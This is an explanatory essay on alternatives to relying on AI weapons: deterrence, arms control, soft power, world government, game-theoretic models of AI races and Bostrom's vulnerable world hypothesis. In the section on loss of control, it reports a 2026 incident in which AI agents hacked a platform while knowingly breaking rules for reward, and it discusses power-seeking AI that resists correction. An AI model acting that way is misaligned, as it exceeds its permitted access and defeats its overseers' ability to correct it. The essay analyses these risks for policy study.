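# Alternatives to military reliance on AI weapons: world government, soft power and deterrence

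## What reliance on AI weapons means, and what the alternatives are

An AI weapon is a military system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find, select or attack targets, or to influence the decision to attack. The term covers both drones that pick out vehicles by themselves and headquarters software that does not fire weapons. The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine are among the states acquiring such systems, and fear of what rivals will deploy drives much of the spending.

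Diplomats, researchers and philosophers have proposed other ways for a state to stay safe. Some would leave the weapons in place and make attack unattractive. Others would limit the weapons by treaty, and a few would remove the need for them by putting the whole world under one government. But a world government could turn totalitarian, with no rival to restrain it.

### Four kinds of AI weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It acts on what its sensors detect and on target characteristics that people have set beforehand, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator steers them and decides when to fire, and some autonomous weapons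 use no AI. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have reportedly used AI to guide swarms of drones over long distances and carry out strikes, according to Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, a peace-research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Public information often doesn't show whether a drone that flew itself to the target area also attacked on its own or waited for a person to approve the strike.

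A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Quaranto's example is the Israeli military, which has relied on AI to identify and locate targets for air strikes in Gaza. In Ukraine, according to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026), AI identifies targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, mobile phones and hacked security cameras. If an officer approves every proposal within seconds, the software has in effect chosen the target. The public rarely learns how much the human does, and Quaranto does not say how long Israeli officers spent on each proposed target or how often they turned one down.

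In an AI-enabled cyber attack, AI helps to find and exploit weaknesses in an opponent's computers and networks. Governments seldom describe their own operations, and written evidence of them more often comes from budgets. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $500 million for a group of AI projects, one of which would automate the department's processes in support of cyber operations. The request does not show how much of an attack a person would direct.

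Nuclear command is the most secretive of the four areas. AI could be used in the systems that warn of an incoming strike, in advising leaders, or in the network that carries orders to the forces. Quaranto writes that the largest militaries want a greater role for AI in command and control, "possibly even" in the management of nuclear weapons, but he names no country or system, so this is evidence of ambition rather than of deployment. The Department of War also asks for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but keeps the details classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the money is for nuclear forces.

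### Why armed forces want them

A defender who faces thousands of drones or fast missiles at once has very little time to assign an interceptor to each, and Ferguson argues that only AI can react quickly enough. He also argues that AI is needed to direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, which no headquarters staff could do by hand.

Weapons without crews can also be cheaper, because they don't have to carry people, protect them or bring them home. They can be small and disposable. Lieutenant General Steven Marks heads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon's drone development task force. He complained in September 2026 that an adversary can send a $100,000 drone against a $2 billion ship, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). That ratio of 20,000 to one overstates the drone's cost advantage,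 since many drones may fail for each one that gets through, but the advantage is large enough to remain even if a good many fail. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), describes a similar calculation by the Russian government, which has turned to large volumes of cheaper weapons, especially drones, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles.

Radio jamming gives militaries a reason to adopt autonomous weapons in particular. A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its pilot, and an opponent who jams the link can stop the attack. A drone that carries its own AI can finish the attack without the link. Falling chip prices now make it practical to put that capability into cheap machines.

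Russia and Ukraine are also short of soldiers. Ferguson puts Russian losses at 35,000 a month against about 29,000 recruits, though these figures are second-hand and deserve caution. Ukraine's General Staff says it is replacing personnel with unmanned ground vehicles (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The country's defence minister told the Kyiv Independent that the armed forces received nearly 15,000 of these vehicles in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

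Most of this reasoning comes from one long war of attrition, with heavy jamming and both armies short of infantry. An island state, or one with no hostile neighbour, cannot assume that the same weapons would serve it as well. Adopting them also brings its own difficulties. Marks described a special forces exercise in Alabama in which troops worked with six to eight different unmanned systems, each requiring a different skill set.

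### The size of the build-up

World military expenditure reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI, up 2.9 per cent in real terms and rising for the eleventh year in a row. Spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 per cent, with increases of 14 per cent in Europe and an estimated 7.4 per cent in China. US spending fell by 7.5 per cent, mainly because Washington approved no new funding for military aid to Ukraine, so the fall is poor evidence of restraint. These totals cover all military spending, and SIPRI does not separate out AI weapons.

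In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the US Department of War asks for $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Less than a third of that, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned vehicles. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones, $13.5 billion to logistics, $4.5 billion to software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion to training, personnel and support. A year earlier the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), though the categories do not match exactly. Budget documents quoted in another DefenseScoop report group remotely operated machines with autonomous ones, so the $53.6 billion overstates spending on AI weapons in the strict sense.

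The $53.6 billion is also only a request. It depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure outside the ordinary yearly appropriations, and by September 2026 the bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass. If it fails, DAWG may have only $1 billion, which would still be more than four times its 2026 budget. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money for a new US command for autonomous warfare depended on the same bill.

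Drone production has grown fastest in Ukraine. Ukraine made more than 4 million drones in 2025 and plans more than 7 million for 2026, according to defence ministry figures cited in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million a year for first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, and President Zelensky has since spoken of 10 million drones, TechRadar reports. Some of these figures are for capacity and others are for actual or planned output. The available figure for Russia comes from its enemy, the Ukrainian General Staff, which says that Russia plans more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026. The United States started from a much lower base. Its December 2025 programme aims for about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion,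 or roughly $2,900 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

A human pilot normally flies an FPV drone using the live picture from its camera. Production totals therefore measure how many airframes manufacturers could fit with AI, not how many AI weapons are in service.

People disagree about whether all this amounts to an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst and the author of two books on military AI, rejected the term in an interview with the Carnegie Council in about 2024. By the best independent estimates he knew, the US military was then spending about 1 per cent of its budget on AI, and he saw intense technological competition but very little arming. His objection is now somewhat weaker, because the 2027 request for autonomy and AI together, including $46 billion for computing infrastructure, comes to $102.5 billion,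 about 7 per cent of the department's total. However, the two percentages measure different things, and his objection would be stronger again if Congress refused the money.

### When possession becomes reliance

A state relies on AI weapons if its security would fail once those weapons failed or an agreement banned them. A state can own many AI weapons without relying on them, and it might be secure under a ban but not if its own weapons failed, or the reverse. If an opponent finds a flaw in the software or a supplier stops delivering chips, the state's weapons can fail while its rival's keep working. A ban that rivals obey removes AI weapons from every side, so the state's security then depends on what each side has left.

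Ukraine's security council credits FPV drones with 60 per cent of the Russian army's losses. Ukraine may have overstated the figure, since it is a party to the war, but it plainly relies on drones. How far it relies on AI is harder to say, because pilots fly so many of them. A mutual ban could hurt Ukraine too, because the fighting would shift back towards artillery and infantry, where Russia's larger population counts for more.

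The United States has a large AI weapons programme but so far relies on it little. Its nuclear submarines, bombers and missiles would still deter an attack if every autonomous drone stopped working tomorrow. Ordinary budget decisions could change this, because each conventional weapon given up to buy drones leaves the country with less to fall back on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress rejects the extra money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones, ExecutiveGov reports.

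When an interviewer asked whether armed forces risk depending on something that will become a problem, Scharre answered "absolutely yes" and pointed to the security holes that come with all digital technology. Marks wants to standardise on one or two systems throughout a formation, which would simplify training but could let a single flaw disable the whole force. Two useful indicators of a state's reliance are how many of its weapons share the same software and whether its units still practise fighting without it.

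It is also unclear whether smaller states could win such a contest. Ferguson argues that large drone forces will need mass production and huge data centres, both of which favour major powers. He calls it a dangerous illusion to believe that drones favour the weaker side, as some observers thought the 2026 war between the United States and Iran had proved. Ferguson is arguing for Western rearmament, so his essay should be read as advocacy. But if he is right about scale, a small country that relies on AI weapons for its defence is competing where it is weakest.

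### The security dilemma and the alternatives

In a security dilemma, one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so they arm in turn. This can happen even when no state plans to attack. Suppose one government buys drones to guard its coast. Its neighbour can count the drones but cannot be sure what they are for, so it buys more of its own, and the first government concludes that it was right to worry. SIPRI's account of 2025 has several cases that fit this pattern. It attributes most of the spending of Algeria and Morocco to the tension between them, and Japan's build-up to worries about China and North Korea. AI makes intentions even harder to read, because an aircraft that needs a pilot's approval may no longer need it after a software update.

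The concept describes states that want to be safe, but some states want territory. Ukraine is arming against an army already on its soil, and that army would not leave if Ukraine showed restraint. An alternative that works only between peaceful governments that fear each other is still worth having, if a state can tell whether its rival is peaceful.

| Alternative | How it would keep a state safe | What the state has to accept |
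|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Rivals hold back because an attack is unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial) or would bring a costly response (deterrence by punishment). | Continued spending on forces, though these need not be AI weapons |
| World state | A single government holds final authority, and a monopoly of major force, over the whole world, so no rival states remain. | The loss of its own armed forces and of the last word |
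| Limited authority | An international body has binding powers over a narrow subject, such as AI weapons, and none beyond it. | Binding decisions from outside on that subject |
| Arms control | States agree to limit certain weapons or uses and check that the others comply. | Limits on its own arsenal, and inspection |
| Soft power | Attraction, rather than threat or payment, leads others to want what the state wants. | Slow results that depend on foreign opinion |
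| Confidence-building measures | Steps such as a hotline or advance notice lower the risk of misreading. | Less secrecy, while all the weapons stay in place |

Most of these alternatives can be combined. Quaranto suggests that governments unwilling to sign a treaty could begin with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs. This suggestion has become more relevant since November 2026, when the main UN forum on autonomous weapons extended its talks for two years without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. Ferguson thinks such treaties are both unwise and unlikely, because states can easily hide software and training data. Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone could detect cheating.

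### Two outcomes to avoid and four tests

The alternatives are meant to avoid both an open-ended arms build-up and a totalitarian world state. In a build-up, each side's purchases give its rival a reason to buy more. SIPRI expects world military spending to keep rising, according to DW's *SIPRI* (2026), and nothing in the security dilemma itself stops the rise. Rulers have always needed soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Ferguson rightly counts removing the human from the weapon as a military advantage, but a world state with such weapons would face neither that refusal nor a foreign rival.

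Four tests make it possible to compare options as unlike as a hotline and a world government.

1. Does it reduce the danger? An option should make war, or defeat in war, less likely than a build-up would. If it lowers the danger of attack and raises the danger of tyranny, both effects belong in the account.
2. Will rivals accept it? Some options need the consent of every major military power, some need one partner, and some, such as strengthening a state's own defences, need nobody's. A proposal that suits only the states already ahead will probably find few takers among the rest.
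3. Can cheating be seen? What matters is whether the others would notice in time to respond. Late discovery may be worth little when the violation is a change of software that takes an afternoon.
4. What happens if it fails? A hotline that nobody answers leaves both governments roughly where they were before they installed it. A state that has scrapped its weapons under a treaty needs months or years to rebuild them, and if a world state turns tyrannical there is no country left outside it to help.

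## Working out whether restraint can pay

A state benefits from restraint when holding back serves it better than racing, given what its rival is likely to do. Whether it does depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone. Most of the writing on those rankings concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, and superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly all of them. The same reasoning applies to AI weapons, but the shared danger is probably much smaller, so the conclusions can differ.

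### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

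*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view but sets out its assumptions fairly. The first two are that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The other two are that a nation's security depends on who gets that lead and that some other actor is racing to build AGI or soon will be. If all of this is true, a government that holds back leaves its future dependent on a rival's goodwill.

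There is also a safety argument for racing. Researchers may need to work with advanced systems to learn how to align AI (make it act as its designers intend), so a slowdown could delay progress on alignment as well as the danger. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety, while a country level with its rival would fall behind if it slowed down to do so.

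Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in October 2024 that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. In January 2026 he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, but carefully, and with controls on chip exports to China, Semafor reported. By September 2026 his emphasis had changed. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. The change shows that the head of a leading developer now publicly argues for a slower pace, but it is weak evidence about the danger itself, because a company near the front may gain from a slowdown that holds others back.

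### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a table of payoffs. Each cell gives State A's payoff and then State B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

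Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does, since 1 beats 0 and 4 beats 3. Next they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The result is a stag hunt, named after hunters who do best by catching a stag together but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

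To escape the dilemma, a government therefore has to show that racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint, not just that a race would be terrible for everyone.

### The two-thirds threshold

Racing alone might be worse, because a country that rushes towards superintelligence can lose control of it even if no rival is racing. In the illustrative table below, this danger lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.5 and for mutual racing to 1.

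| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and racing is still the best reply to racing. A's choice depends on the probability, *p*, that B holds back:

- Holding back gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.
- Racing gives A an expected payoff of 2.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 1.5*p*.
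- Holding back is better when 3*p* > 1 + 1.5*p*, so 1.5*p* > 1, and *p* > 2/3.

A gains 0.5 by holding back if B does the same and loses 1 if B races. The possible loss is twice the possible gain, so A does better on average by holding back only if B is more than twice as likely to hold back as to race.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, A gains 2 or loses 1, and the threshold falls to one third. If A values being dominated at −2 instead of 0, the illustrative threshold rises to six sevenths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers should be given any weight, and nobody has measured these payoffs. The calculation still shows what would make restraint easier. A state that could survive a rival's success, such as one with a secure nuclear deterrent, has less to lose by trusting and can accept a lower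 *p*.

*p* is not fixed either, because a government that races gives its rival a reason to race, as in any security dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless. In the illustrative table, the better choice in that case is to race, which scores 1, while holding back scores 0. But they note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by an adversary, and a government that accepted this might hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

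A government can identify its situation by answering two questions, provided that it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| Does racing pay if the rival holds back? | Does racing pay if the rival races? | Situation | What restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties or checks that change the payoffs |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt | Enough confidence that the rival will hold back |
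| Yes | No | Chicken | A way to stop each side from trying to make the other give way |
| No | No | No dilemma | Only that each side understands its own interest |

Many AI weapons probably belong in the first row. If only one state fields a large drone force, it gains a military advantage without risking its own destruction through a software fault. AI in nuclear warning systems is closer to superintelligence in this respect, since a false alarm could ruin both countries.

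### How racing erodes safety

A developer can choose how much safety to give up, as well as whether to race, which is the only choice in the tables. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

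A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little advantage by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The reduction also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it might have won anyway and its system is now less safe. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the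 maximum of 1, so more teams or more enmity lead to less safety.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

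Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader needs to be only as reckless as the runner-up forces it to be, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, again up to 1. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore push each other towards taking no precautions. In this model, ignorance is never worse than partial or full information, but full information can be better than partial. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when all capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

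The model leaves out governments, inspections and the option of not racing, and it assumes that teams judge the risk correctly, so its percentages are not forecasts. It does suggest that states should be careful about what they reveal. News that a rival is two months behind could lead both sides to take fewer precautions, but news that the rival is keeping its precautions would not.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps comes close to the opposite view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. She argues that states miscalculate when they cannot see how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race would shorten this dangerous period. She worries about war through misjudgement, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about accidents through haste, so more openness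 could reduce the first danger and increase the second. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out, which is another prisoner's dilemma.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: the country could lose, the race could set off a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They observe that at most one country can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

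War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may think it would win. One side may also not know that hackers are already in its systems. A state might also attack to stop a rival from pulling ahead for good. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would be greater if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself, known as an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for such a crisis.

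Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals nobody intended and resists correction. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar's review that year concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues also cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident makes it harder to assume that developers will keep control by default, though it does not show that a superintelligence would try to seize power.

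Racing makes this danger worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Many safety methods also depend on someone being able to stop development. A test that finds a dangerous system achieves little if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to delay it.

The race model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety, since a wide gap lets the leader take more precautions. But Rendall and colleagues object that he takes too much for granted. China would have to hold off attacking while it fell behind, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with losses Washington could bear. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Even if all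 that went well, the resulting monopoly could help a dictator at home.

### Is there a decisive advantage to win?

If winning does not bring dominance, racing alone is worth less than the 4 in the original table. The argument for dominance is that AGI could automate most work, including AI research, so a small lead would grow into an economic lead and then a military one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be too gradual for that. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but a rival at level 29 would be much harder to dominate. Followers can also catch up by training their systems on the outputs of the leader's model, or by stealing the model itself. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most capable states. A rival could also sabotage the leader, and slow progress in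 robotics could delay turning designs into large numbers of weapons.

James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state take much territory from a nuclear-armed one. A disarming strike would have to work the first time, against an enemy with many possible countermeasures, and nobody could test it beforehand. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also objects to arguments that credit superintelligence with any power physics allows. If it had such powers, he replies, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for a country to trust even its own leaders with them.

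Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge the limits of what a superintelligence could do. They compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. An intelligence explosion could also create a large lead before followers could copy or steal anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that developers would be most likely to lose control of their AI during such an explosion, and that a state that had lost control would not dominate anyone. These doubts about a decisive advantage make racing alone look less attractive, but they don't rule such an advantage out.

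### Companies, governments and beliefs

The payoff tables treat each state as a single actor, but private companies lead AI development, and Miles Brundage, who also writes in the RAND collection, gives evidence that competition makes them cut corners on safety. By 2025 outside testing of new models typically lasted days or weeks, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to weaken their safeguards if competitors weakened theirs.

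A company that comes first keeps the profit but bears only part of the harm from a disaster, which the whole world shares. Companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when their governments are in a stag hunt. A government can change this at home through regulation, without its rival's agreement. It has less influence over developers elsewhere, and a 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Having more developers makes it less likely that all of them will hold back, even when each is fairly trustworthy. If four developers decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, just below the illustrative threshold.

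Leaders also act on the payoffs they believe they face. A president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will see the original prisoner's dilemma and race, whatever the real danger. Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief is likely, and suggest it may make leaders less inclined to start a preventive war but also less careful about rogue AI. Even leaders who recognise the danger may race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom they quote, warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Such officials fear defeat so much that they would hold back only if they were nearly certain the rival would too.

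### Are China and the United States racing?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supports the claim that it is racing. He concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of that claim, including technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download. Since they wrote in 2025, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for computing infrastructure has somewhat weakened their point about investment.

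There is also some evidence that China is racing, though it is weaker. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Brundage cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google, and a report that Chinese companies flew hard drives abroad to get around US chip controls. Companies trying to catch up would do these things whether or not Beijing had decided to race. But a secret state programme would leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence for one should not count for much. There is good reason to doubt confident claims of a Chinese race, but the evidence does not establish that the chance of Chinese restraint is above two thirds.

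American intentions are easier to document, but the evidence is mixed. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. Still, an analyst in Beijing reading American public statements would find more evidence of racing than an analyst in Washington would find about China.

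### Signs of a prisoner's dilemma

The clearest sign that racing alone had become attractive would be a lead that kept growing from one generation of AI to the next and that rivals could no longer close by copying or theft. Another sign would be reliable methods of controlling advanced AI. These would make everyone safer from accidents, but they would also remove much of the danger that discourages racing alone. In the illustrative table, the payoff for racing alone could then rise from 2.5 back above 3.

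Other signs come from the rival's behaviour, such as taking over its AI companies, stopping researchers from travelling, ending the release of open models or building hidden data centres. But a government might do all this out of fear and still prefer mutual restraint. Its response when the other side slows down is more revealing. In a stag hunt, a rival that notices the slowdown and believes in it should slow down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by pressing ahead. A state can find out which situation it is in, without giving up much, by making a short, visible pause that it can reverse.

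Cooperation on safety offers a similar test, since neither country benefits if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A rival might turn down comparable help with AI because it doubted the danger or suspected a trick, so one refusal would not settle the matter. Nor would one company ignoring a pause. The case that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma would be much stronger if the rival government promised restraint and then helped its companies to speed up.

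## Judging the case for a world government

States in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it if someone punished the side that broke its promise. Courts and police do this within a country, but nobody does it between countries. A world state would do this with its monopoly on major force, and the competition in AI weapons would end.

No major power is proposing a world government. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described the idea as returning to mainstream scholarship on international relations, but the legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, thinks recent nationalist politics have made a world government even less likely. The argument still matters to governments now because a state with a large enough lead in AI might be able to impose a world government, and anyone designing a weaker international body has to decide how much power is too much.

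### From anarchy to a monopoly of force

The argument for a world government starts from the claim that states cannot bind themselves to promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. Thomas Hobbes described the same problem among individuals in *Leviathan* (1651) and concluded that they should submit to a sovereign. He did not extend this remedy to states, because he thought kings who stood ready for war still protected their subjects' work and trade, which made anarchy between kingdoms bearable.

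Advocates of a world government argue that technology makes war more destructive until states can no longer tolerate having no authority above them. Treaties may help for a time, but a state that has only promised to disarm can rearm in a crisis. Advocates therefore conclude that lasting safety requires one body to hold all the major weapons.

In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell called for an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force, and he was willing to press the Soviet Union to join even at the risk of war. Albert Einstein had proposed in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found a world government and entrust it with the secret of the bomb. It would control military matters, and its only other power would be to intervene where a minority was oppressing a majority. Einstein feared the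 tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. Governments considered only a much narrower scheme, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and did not adopt it.

Immanuel Kant had accepted the start of the argument but not its conclusion. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that reason required states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals had. He expected states to refuse, so he settled for a federation that aimed to prevent war but had no power to coerce its members. He also thought separate states were better than a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, and that such a power would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy.

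The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will eventually form. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that individuals and groups struggle to have others recognise them as equals, while anarchy makes weapons and wars steadily more destructive. These pressures push states through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. He guesses that this will take one or two centuries. He thinks a world empire founded on conquest would not last, because its subjects would go on struggling for recognition.

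Each part of the argument goes further than the evidence supports. States have kept some important promises without a world government. Somin cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which curbed the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons have clearly made war more destructive, but it is much less clear that drones have. A monopoly of force prevents war only while it lasts. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 took place inside a single empire, China, and probably killed at least 20 million people.

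### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general form of the argument. He uses the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship and a dominant superintelligence would all qualify. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, argues that such an order would reduce most large dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. The exception is a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

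Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions cannot be undone. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

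The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also cannot reliably cooperate with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have varied motives, with many pursuing their own interests and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

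Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | How disaster comes about | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few destructive people act on their own | Surveillance and policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
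| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to emissions than it really is | Very many people each do a little harm for ordinary gain | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Responsible people miss a hidden danger | More caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

AI weapons belong mainly to type 2a, and Bostrom lists vast swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence among the possible sources of this vulnerability. If striking first with such weapons were safe and waiting were fatal, each government might attack out of fear, though all would be better off if none did. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution simple, because it could forbid every state to use the technology destructively. It could send inspectors wherever necessary, or keep its own arsenal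 against any state that tried to rearm.

Bostrom's best-known proposal, the "High-tech Panopticon", addresses type 1. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings as they arrive, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which today would be over 8,000 people.

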